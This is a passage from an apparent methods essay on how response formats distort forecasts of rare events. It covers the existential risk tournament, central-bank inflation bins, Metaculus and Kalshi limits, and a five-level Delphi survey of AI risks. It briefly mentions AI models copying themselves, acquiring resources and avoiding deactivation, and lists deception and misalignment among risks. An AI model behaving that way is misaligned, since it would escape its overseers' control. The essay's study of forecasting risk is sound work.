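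The tournament data partly support the staff member. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.0043% from natural causes, and the experts' figure for natural causes was almost identical. People who could only say "very unlikely" wouldn't produce such a pattern. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.225%, less than a factor of two from their tournament answer. That survey also used percentages, though, so it tests only consistency within one format.

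However, one participant later recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, so not all of them were fluent with probabilities. The tournament's background material on AI risk also supplied anchors, listing seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant who put the risk at 22% suspected that others had treated a published estimate of 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and stayed below it. Experts who have already thought through a risk can be less swayed by a new format, but many of them formed their views around numbers that earlier surveys had collected as percentages.

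### Rounding and the range from 1 to 99

On a percentage scale, most people treat the whole numbers from 1 to 99 as the available answers, so 1% becomes the smallest probability short of "impossible". The layout of a scale can encourage this. On a slider 10 centimetres long, 1% is one millimetre from the end and 0.2% is a fifth of a millimetre from it. The odds format has the opposite weakness, because typing an extra zero takes no effort and divides the probability by ten.

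Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction from AI is 0.2%, or 1 in 500, and the form accepts only whole percentages. The nearest is 0%, which erases the risk. If she thinks 0% would wrongly imply that extinction is impossible, she will enter 1%, five times her belief. With eight billion people alive, her belief implies 16 million expected deaths, while her possible answers imply either none or 80 million. The error grows as the belief gets smaller:

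| Belief | Nearest whole percentage | Answer if she avoids zero | Overstatement if she avoids zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% | none |
| 0.38% | 0% | 1% | 2.6 times |
| 0.2% | 0% | 1% | 5 times |
| 0.0043% | 0% | 1% | about 230 times |
| 1 in 30 million | 0% | 1% | 300,000 times |

Asking more people doesn't correct the rounding error. If 100 forecasters all believe 0.2% and round to the nearest whole percent, their combined answer is 0%. If they all round up to avoid zero, it is 1%. The average would be 0.2% only if exactly 20 rounded up and the other 80 rounded down, and even then the median would be 0%.

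Rounding can also make a panel look more certain than it is. A commenter on the tournament's results noticed the narrow confidence intervals around the group medians, and another suggested rounding as a cause. If 40 of 80 forecasters answer exactly 1%, with 20 below and 20 above, almost any random resample of the panel will also have a median of 1%. The confidence interval therefore shrinks to a single point, even though the forecasters disagree and each may be very unsure.

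Whole percentages would have hidden much of what the Forecasting Research Institute learned from a later project on AI risk. The project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%, a ratio of about 170 to 1. With 1% as the lowest answer, the ratio would have been 20 to 1. The sceptics also said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A form with a minimum of 1% would have recorded no change.

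Evidence from ordinary forecasting suggests that such small differences are often informative. Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and their co-authors rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to coarser scales and scored them again. Mellers told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories reduced accuracy, most of all for the best forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

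### The 2025 accuracy report

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and that the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This fits the staff member's view that the public is a poor guide to how the tournament's forecasters would behave, at least on questions with a near-term answer.

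Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. On three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 7% to 20%, and experts 21% to 44%. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, and the four results share a common cause, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. They still suggest that many forecasters gave too little weight to very fast progress. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

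None of this reveals much about answers below 1%. Suppose that all 38 questions had concerned rare and unrelated events, each with the same probability:

| True probability of each event | Chance that none of the 38 happens |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 0.2% | 93% |
| 1 in 30 million | almost 100% |

If none of the events happened, that would count against a probability of 5%, but it would barely distinguish 1% from 0.2%, and it couldn't distinguish 0.2% from 1 in 30 million. The institute would need about 5,000 questions on events with a 0.2% chance to expect even ten of them to happen.

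A short record can reward people for ignoring the tail, because someone who enters 0% for every rare disaster has a perfect score until the first one happens. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, and the institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't occur.

The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views on long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the first 38 results give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. More questions will resolve in 2030, and a few could test answers near 1%. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The extinction questions for 2030 will be almost useless for scoring. For AI, the median forecasts imply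 a 99.9999% chance of survival among superforecasters and 99.98% among experts, so survival would barely separate their scores, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### Practice on events with known rates

Researchers can test formats without waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve by asking about accidental deaths. They can look up how many people die each year from lightning or falling refrigerators, ask participants for those probabilities in several formats and see which format produces the smallest errors. Pavel Atanasov, who had planned this line of research with Karger and Tetlock, leads one such experiment. The three had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that ordinary tournaments suit extinction risks badly because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

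Karger said in 2024 that some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but that the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people and didn't know whether the result would last. The institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work in its summary of the 2025 accuracy report.

Readers of the institute's research plans have suggested a format that avoids both whole percentages and a list of vivid examples. The forecaster first chooses an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrows the range. The form would also check her answers against one another. If she gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics, it would display the implied 80% natural share of biological risk and prompt her to confirm that she meant it. The same check would have caught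 the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million if respondents had also estimated the risk from asteroids.

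## Fixed bins and limits in inflation surveys and on forecasting platforms

A form that makes forecasters choose an order of magnitude first is a binned format, and the bins offered can change their answers. Most of the evidence comes from economics, because central banks have for years asked households to divide 100% of probability among ranges of future inflation. Inflation is a much less extreme subject than extinction, but researchers studying it can assign bins at random, survey thousands of people and compare the answers with official statistics.

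### The New York Fed's ten bins

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks households for the "percent chance" that inflation over the next 12 months will fall in each of ten bins. Eight closed bins cover rates from −12% to 12%, where negative rates mean falling prices. The four bins nearest zero are two percentage points wide, and the other four are four points wide. Two open bins cover rates below −12% and above 12%. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, uses the same scale in its household survey.

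Survey designers usually try to make the closed bins wide enough that few people need the open ones. This worked from 2017 to 2019, when New York respondents put less than 7% of their probability on average in the top bin, for inflation above 12%. In March 2022, with inflation high, they put more than a fifth there, according to *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023). The survey doesn't show how far above 12% they thought inflation would go. A 20% probability in the top bin adds 2.8 percentage points to the average forecast if respondents thought inflation would average 14% in those cases, but 6 points if they thought it would average 30%.

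### Thirteen versions of one question

Becker, Duersch and Eife tested how much the bins shape the answers. In December 2021, when official inflation was 7.2%, they surveyed a representative US sample of 1,301 people through Prolific and randomly gave each person either the New York Fed's scale or one of 12 altered versions. After exclusions, each version had about 100 respondents. Four of the altered scales moved every bin limit up or down, four multiplied every limit by a constant, and four split or merged the bins near zero. The table shows the first eight alongside the original. The spread is the standard deviation of a respondent's own forecast, averaged over respondents.

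| Scale | Range of the closed bins | Average forecast | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | −12% to 12% | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| Down 12 points | −24% to 0% | −0.3% | 3.8 |
| Down 4 points | −16% to 8% | 4.3% | 3.3 |
| Up 4 points | −8% to 16% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
| Up 12 points | 0% to 24% | 8.2% | 3.5 |
| A quarter as wide | −3% to 3% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| Half as wide | −6% to 6% | 4.6% | 1.8 |
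| Twice as wide | −24% to 24% | 6.2% | 6.1 |
| Four times as wide | −48% to 48% | 11.0% | 8.9 |

Shifting the scale changed the probabilities people reported. On average, respondents gave falling prices a probability of 36% on the lowest scale, 9% on the New York Fed's scale and 3% on the highest. Becker and colleagues then asked the same people whether they expected prices to rise or fall, and by how much, and the shift had no clear effect on these answers. At least 93 of the 98 or 99 people in each shifted group expected a rise, and their single-number forecasts did not differ significantly from those of the group given the New York Fed's scale.

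Stretching the scale similarly increased the spread of respondents' forecasts. They used about six bins on average, however wide the bins were. The range from 0% to 8% inflation covers three of the New York Fed's bins but only one on the widest scale, so a respondent who uses the same number of bins on both appears much less certain on the widest scale. Three of the scales directly measure the probability of inflation above 8% or deflation of more than 8%. That probability was 32% on the original scale, 39% on the one twice as wide and 47% on the one four times as wide. Respondents were randomly assigned to the scales, so the groups had no reason to hold different beliefs.

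The effect also appeared outside the online US sample. In June 2022 the Bundesbank tested two of the altered scales in its own survey, with 4,094 usable responses in all. Raising every limit by four points cut the average probability of falling prices from 7.1% to 3.7%. In the US sample, Becker and colleagues found little evidence that education, financial literacy or knowing the central bank's inflation target made people less susceptible to the effect.

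### Partition dependence

Psychologists had already found partition dependence in simpler questions. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggested that it arises because people typically start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know.

Even the wording of a question can suggest a partition. In a 2003 study, Fox and Rottenstreich asked people for the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the coming week. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day?" suggests two cases and a starting point of one-half, while "Will the hottest day be Sunday?" suggests seven cases and a starting point of one-seventh. Answers leaned toward the starting point that the wording suggested. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported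 the effect but found it more dependent on context than expected.

A simple formula describes the pull:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/n

Here n is the number of bins, k is the number of bins that make up the event, and w is the weight on equal shares. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses this type of model, a weighted combination of the support for an event and a prior belief.

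The formula fits the inflation results for extreme rates quite well. Rates beyond 8% take up four of the ten bins on the New York Fed's scale, six on the scale twice as wide and eight on the widest. With w at 0.4 and an underlying belief of 26%, the formula gives 32%, 40% and 48%, within about a point of the actual answers. But w varies between scales, and the same calculation for the other shifted and compressed scales gives values from about 0.1 to almost 0.7.

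For rare catastrophes, even a small w does a lot of damage. With four bins and a w of 0.1, the forecaster's 1% for AI damage above $1 billion becomes 3.4%, as in the earlier example, and the open last bin still hides its severity. The obvious remedy is to split that bin at $10 billion and $100 billion, which makes six bins. With the same w, her answers compare as follows:

| Damage | Her belief | Stated with four bins | Stated with six bins |
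|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion | 1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Over $10 billion | 0.1% | not asked | 3.4% |
| Over $100 billion | 0.01% | not asked | 1.7% |

The extra bins raise the total probability of passing $1 billion and multiply her figure for the worst category by almost 170. They also distort the shape of the tail. The probabilities she believes fall tenfold with each step, which is an α of 1, but the ones she states fall only by about half, which implies an α of about 0.3. An analyst would conclude that she expects far more damage from the worst incidents than she does. Any survey that sorts AI harms into severity levels faces the same trade-off between hiding severity in a single open bin and using several narrow bins that can exaggerate it.

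Becker and colleagues also considered a more charitable explanation, that respondents treat the scale as information. If a central bank puts 0% in the middle, a sensible person might infer that its economists think rates near 0% are likely. Moving the scale down 12 points lowered the average forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up 12 points raised it by only 2.6, an asymmetry that fits this explanation. But people who had learned something from the scale should have used it in the next two questions, and they apparently didn't. Under either explanation, an analyst who reads the stated probabilities as beliefs independent of the scale will be misled. Treating the scale as information may matter more in forecasts of catastrophes, because most people know less about the chance of a $100 billion AI accident than about the price of food.

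### Limits that fall in the wrong place

The averages for two of the altered scales need extra caution. On the scale from −24% to 0%, respondents had to put all the probability they gave to rising prices into one open bin. On the narrowest scale, the top bin began at 3%, less than half the actual inflation rate. Becker and colleagues had to assume a width for the open bins to calculate averages, and they chose twice the width of the neighbouring bin. The top bin on the narrowest scale therefore runs from 3% to 5%, so an average computed from bin midpoints can't exceed 4%, whatever respondents believed. For this reason, they also compared the probabilities of ranges that two scales shared, such as falling prices, which doesn't require assuming a bin width.

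Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, reanalysed the data without fitting a curve to each person's answers. They took the average forecast on each scale and measured how far its quantiles lay from the matching quantiles on the New York Fed's scale. They then split this distance into parts due to location and spread.

For the scale moved down 12 points, the average distance was 4.6 percentage points of inflation, of which 1.8 came from location and 2.7 from spread. The contribution from spread was larger than might be expected, since the bins kept their widths. Resin and colleagues attributed it to "artificial truncation" combined with the recent surge in inflation. Much of what people expected lay above the last limit. Truncation also explained why the two narrowest scales lowered the forecasts as well as compressing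 them.

Their results still depend on how they treat the open bins, which record only a total probability. When comparing two scales, they let neither distribution extend past the higher of the two top limits. This avoids inventing differences in the tail but also excludes any real differences beyond that limit.

The choice of bins affects professional forecasters' answers too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, has regularly added or removed bins as conditions changed. In *Survey design and professional forecasters*, Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) studied a 2014 change in bin widths and found that measured uncertainty about inflation shifted significantly, although true uncertainty had stayed almost constant. Becker and colleagues cite a finding by Glas and Hartmann that professionals use only slightly more bins when the bins are half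 as wide, so their stated uncertainty drops.

If survey designers keep the old bins in a crisis, probability collects in the open-ended bin, which hides how bad forecasters think things could get. If they add bins, the answers change partly because the question has changed. Becker and colleagues suggest running both versions side by side for a while. They also suggest centring each person's scale on that person's best guess. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, by Becker, Duersch and colleagues, reports tests of scales closer to households' current expectations. A personal scale should reduce the pull toward an irrelevant centre, but it still has an outermost limit, and the important outcomes in a catastrophe may lie well beyond it.

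### Filling in the bins on Kalshi

Prediction markets produce bins indirectly. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, one contract might pay one dollar if monthly inflation exceeds 0.3%, and another might pay the same if it exceeds 0.4%. If they trade at 30 cents and 12 cents, the prices imply an 18% chance that inflation will be above 0.3% but no higher than 0.4%. All outcomes above the highest contract's threshold fall into one open bin. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) built 522 such distributions for 85 releases of US inflation data, covering headline inflation and "core" inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

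Contract thresholds don't always match the level an analyst cares about. Suppose there are contracts at 0.3% and 0.5%, with a 20% probability in the bin between them, and she wants the chance of exceeding 0.4%. The bin adds nothing to her estimate if she places all its probability at the lower end, 10 percentage points if she spreads it evenly, and 20 if she places it all at the upper end.

Angelini checked how much such choices affected one of his main results, that traders give high inflation a larger probability after the previous figure exceeds economists' forecasts. The table gives his estimated increase in that probability, in percentage points, when the previous figure is 0.1 points above the forecast.

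| How the rule treats probability within a bin | Inflation above 0.3% | Above 0.4% | Above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Midpoint | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Spread evenly | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Upper end | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

The estimated effect is positive under every rule, but its size depends on the rule. The largest estimate is 1.4 times the smallest at 0.3% and about twice the smallest at the two higher thresholds. At 0.5%, the lower-end estimate is not clearly different from zero. These estimates are changes in tail probabilities, and the probabilities themselves could differ between rules by more or less than this. Still, monthly inflation of 0.5% is not extreme, and the choice of rule should matter more where contracts are further apart.

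The loss of information is clearer at the bottom of Angelini's probability range. He sorted the distributions into thirds by the implied chance of inflation above 0.4%. A week before the release, the lowest third had an average implied chance of 0.0%, but inflation passed 0.4% in 5 of those 25 cases. For the lowest third an hour before the release, inflation passed 0.4% in 2 of 26 cases. The open bin may explain some of these zeros. If the highest contract is at 0.3% and the neighbouring bins are 0.1 points wide, the midpoint rule places the whole open bin at 0.35%, so no probability remains above 0.4%. Thin trading and old prices could also have contributed.

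Even so, the bins kept information that a single forecast would have lost. In 30 cases the market's average forecast was within 0.05 points of the economists' consensus, but its probability of inflation above 0.4% was in the highest third. Inflation was then above 0.4% in half of those cases.

### Floors and range limits on Metaculus

Forecasting platforms also restrict probabilities directly. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus accepts answers from 0.1% to 99.9%. These limits keep penalties under Metaculus' logarithmic score finite. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score ranges from −897 at worst to +99.9 at best.

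The lowest probability a forecaster can enter on Metaculus is 0.1%. This limit is harmless for ordinary questions, but it rules out answers such as one in a million, the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030. Raising that forecast to 0.1% multiplies it by a thousand, which turns 8,000 expected deaths into 8 million. The forecaster has almost no reason to mind, because if humanity survives, entering 0.1% instead of one in a million lowers her score by about a seventh of a point. A reader who sees 0.1% can't tell whether she believes that figure or would have entered a lower one.

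Questions about quantities also have a range, and each edge can be closed or open. A closed edge works like a closed top bin. An open edge lets the forecaster put some probability outside the range, but the platform doesn't record how that probability is distributed. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast as if the question were yes-or-no. On a question about AI damage with an open edge at $100 billion, a forecaster would therefore get the same score whether the damage was $101 billion or $10 trillion.

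Inside the range, forecasters use sliders to combine up to four bell-shaped curves. In an early announcement, *numerical question updates*, Metaculus replaced the normal curve with a logistic one because the logistic tail is less punishing. A logistic tail falls exponentially, so it is still thin. On a logarithmic axis, however, the same curve becomes a Pareto tail in the original units, so the choice of axis can determine whether a forecast has a thin or a heavy tail. At that time, forecasters couldn't enter the out-of-range probability. The software calculated it from the curve, so the probability of an extreme outcome depended on how the forecaster had described the likely ones.

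Metaculus then adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve, or about 1% of probability across the range. This prevents extreme penalties, but it can also raise a tail's probability too high. Suppose the AI damage question has an evenly spaced range from zero to $100 billion. Nine-tenths of that range lies above $10 billion, so damage between $10 billion and $100 billion gets at least 0.9%, ten times the 0.09% our forecaster believes. On a logarithmic range from $1 million to $100 billion, the same outcomes take up one-fifth of the axis and get at least 0.2%. The platform also caps the curve's height at about 35, but this affects very sharply peaked forecasts and has little effect on tails.

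Automated forecasters (bots) submit a whole cumulative curve, usually as 201 points. The platform requires each point to be at least 0.005 percentage points above the one before, which produces the same 1% layer, and an open edge must have at least 0.1% of the probability beyond it. A bot's language model typically outputs only a handful of percentiles, such as the 10th, 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 90th, and software fills in the rest. If the highest of these is the 90th, the software supplies the entire top tenth of the distribution. Very little of the upper tail may then be based on the model's output, though it looks as detailed as the rest of the curve.

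Some bot makers add stricter limits. *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say* reports a survey of bots from the fall of 2025, in which capping predictions at a maximum and minimum was the practice that most distinguished the winners, with a correlation of 0.48. Capping makes sense when the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but a successful bot's lowest probabilities may then reflect its maker's lower limit and give very little information about the event.

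### Price steps in prediction markets

A market's smallest price step can act like a platform's minimum. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if AI damage exceeds $100 billion, and prices move in whole cents. A trader who believes the chance is 0.01% thinks the contract is worth a hundredth of a cent, but the lowest price at which she can sell it is one cent. To earn that cent, before fees, she would have to set aside 99 cents until the question resolves. Many traders will find better uses for their money, so the price can stay at one cent even if everyone thinks it is far too high. If nobody will pay even one cent, there may be no trades, and an analyst who records this as a probability of zero understates the risk.

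The table shows what several of these limits would do to the forecaster's 0.01% for damage above $100 billion.

| Limit | Lowest probability it allows | Effect on her 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric range closed at $100 billion | 0% | Cut off |
| Numeric range on Metaculus with an open edge at $100 billion | 0.1% | Multiplied by 10 |
| Yes-or-no question on Metaculus | 0.1% | Multiplied by 10 |
| Market contract stuck at one cent | 1% | Multiplied by 100 |

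A price floor distorts estimates even more across a series of contracts. Suppose the market has contracts at $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and traders share the forecaster's beliefs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. If all three contracts trade at one cent, the differences between their prices imply no chance of damage between $1 billion and $100 billion and a 1% chance of damage above $100 billion. The expected payout on the insurance policy that covers all damage between those two levels is about $46 million under the traders' beliefs but $990 million under these prices. Only the first contract's price matches those beliefs, and an analyst who used it alone would at least have known that she had no information about severity.

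## Five severity levels in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on AI risk. They were asked how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The form was much like the central banks' inflation surveys, with levels of harm instead of ranges of inflation. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies take no further precautions. The highest averages were just over 20%, close to the 20% that the top level would get if someone divided 100% equally among the five levels.

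### How the experts answered

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so panel sizes ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

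MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which ran the study, asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over the next five years. Experts divided 100 points among the levels in each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

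The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
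| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. An outcome therefore counts as catastrophic if it meets any one of ten conditions, and a loss of $100 billion is enough even if no one dies.

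### The results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
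|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

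The severity score is a poor guide to tail risk. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the score is the average of the severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by their probabilities. The step from severe to catastrophic therefore counts the same as the step from negligible to minor. As a result, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics had the same score, although their chances of catastrophe differed by five percentage points. AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, missed the top five despite a chance of catastrophe of about 17%, while false information was included with 12.8%.

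### What an equal split could explain

Partition dependence would pull answers for the top level toward 20%, an equal share among the five levels. Four of the five intervals in the table include 20%, and the fifth, for false information, is entirely below it.

With five levels, the formula used for the inflation surveys makes the stated probability (1 − w) × belief + w × 20%, where w is again the weight on equal shares. Solving it for the belief gives:

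| Stated chance of catastrophe | Belief if w is 0.1 | Belief if w is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 16.6% | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| 12% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| 7% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The pull barely changes the highest figures, because they are already near 20%, and it can't produce an average above 20% unless some experts believe in a higher chance. It changes low figures much more. With w at 0.25, a panel that saw no chance of catastrophe would still report 5%, so the format could most easily have created the finding that all 24 risks stay above 5% even with mitigations. For competitive dynamics, w can't have been above 0.35, because the answer would then have been higher than the reported 7% whatever the experts believed.

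The experts did not split their points evenly across the five levels. An even split gives an average severity of exactly 3, and the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49. For dangerous capabilities, the 78.5 points outside the top level have an average severity of about 3.1. An even split of those points would average 2.5, so the experts put more of them on "substantial" and "severe" than on the lowest levels. Some experts left levels empty or nearly empty. For discrimination, one expert put 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm, and for disinformation, another put only 0.1% on each of the two lowest levels.

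The experts also disagreed widely. An interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the average of roughly 120 answers implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If most of the experts had given the five levels equal shares, their answers would have clustered at 20% and the interval would have been far narrower.

The two scenarios used the same severity levels, so a format effect alone would have left the estimates unchanged. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by almost half for dangerous capabilities and for weapons, and by more than half for competitive dynamics. The experts were therefore responding to the scenario, but perhaps fairly mechanically, since average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for each of the 24 risks. One expert noticed that they had shifted their estimates by about five percentage points and wondered how much cognitive bias lay behind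 such round numbers.

Differences between risks are also evidence against a pure format effect, but weaker evidence, because different people rated different risks. A separate question avoids this problem by having all the experts see the full list and choose the three risks that concerned them most, without giving probabilities. Random choices would have put each risk on 12.5% of the top-three lists. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared on 26.8%, power centralization on 23.5% and dangerous capabilities on 21.6%, so three of the five most severe risks also stood out when the experts had no severity levels to choose from. The match was far from complete, however, since overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity.

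Changes between rounds are limited evidence of whether the severity levels distorted answers, because the levels stayed the same throughout and a distortion that everyone shared could survive all three rounds. The paper reports severity figures only for the final round, although the raw data are public. Some experts wrote that they had changed their scores after reading others' comments, while others wrote that they had kept theirs. The survey also prefilled each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged, and showed histograms of the panel's answers, which could have spread the distortion. A direct test would randomly assign experts four or seven levels, as Becker and colleagues did with inflation bins.

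### Averages and medians

Every probability in the results is a mean across the panel. Saeri and colleagues note that the experts disagreed most about the tail. When experts disagree widely, the mean can be far from what a typical expert believes. As an invented example, suppose 90 of 120 experts give a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 30 give 71%. The mean is 21.5%, the same as the study's mean for dangerous capabilities, but the median is 5%. The standard deviation is about 29 points, close to the 26 that the published interval implies.

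The paper doesn't report medians for the catastrophic level. They are probably below the means, because a standard deviation larger than the mean usually indicates many low answers and a few very high ones. A headline such as "experts see a 21.5% chance" would therefore give the panel's average, which may be far from most members' estimates.

Unlike a median, the mean reflects the warnings of a pessimistic minority, but it also reflects the answers of people who understood the question differently. Comments on cyberattacks, scams and false information all treat $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, which is $100 billion spread over five years. The comment on cyberattacks adds that attacks involving AI already cost far more than that. Anyone who adds up losses this way has reason to put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic", while someone who imagines a single $100 billion attack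 might put 5 points there. The question permits both readings, and the average of the two answers fits neither.

### Where the levels begin and end

Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes in the definitions of the levels could move individual risks across the 10% line. They had already raised the minimum loss for the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion, because the six experts who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low and estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime already exceeded it. They left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. One participant asked which category to use for such losses.

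The upper end of the gap is ten times the lower end. On the forecaster's AI damage curve, nine-tenths of the probability of damage above $10 billion falls in the gap. Her answer for the top level is therefore ten times as high if she counts those losses as catastrophic rather than severe.

The definitions may not represent equal severity across kinds of harm either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. By contrast, a participant calculated that if one million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost a year's work, this would qualify as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

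Like any open top bin, the catastrophic level hides severity. One million deaths and the extinction of eight billion people receive the same label, although one is 8,000 times the other. For dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance is compatible with all of the following:

| What "catastrophic" means to the panel | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Financial losses only | None |
| One million deaths | 215,000 |
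| Human extinction | 1.7 billion |

Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with those from the existential risk tournament, where estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Even the highest of these is about one-sixtieth of 21.5%. Different people answered, but the gap suggests that much of the probability in the top level belongs to disasters far short of extinction. The paper also reports agreement "within an order of magnitude" with forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support for the study's figures because the question's death threshold is a thousand times lower than the top level's, and a tenfold margin around 20% runs from 2% to 100%.

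The five-level format loses information about very unlikely outcomes. One expert commented on AI welfare, the risk that people might mistreat AIs capable of suffering. The expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounted to nothing, but thought that in the remaining cases the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. On the form, this expert's answer looks almost the same as that of someone who dismisses the risk completely. The experts' average probability of catastrophe for AI welfare was still above 5%, although the scale had no category for harm to AI systems and the experts interpreted the question in different ways.

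Public accounts of the study tended to describe the top severity level in terms of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that "could kill millions", and mentioned the financial threshold only later. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that nuclear power or aviation would treat risks at the 10% level as intolerable. That is certainly true of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but much less clear for a 10% chance of $100 billion in lost wages across the world economy, and the study's results don't distinguish between the two.

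MIT Sloan also warns against combining the 24 probabilities into a single figure. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the categories overlap, so a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The number of categories was also a choice. With w at 0.25, each new category would have its own 5% probability, so a longer list of risks would raise the combined figure even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

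### The AI Impacts surveys

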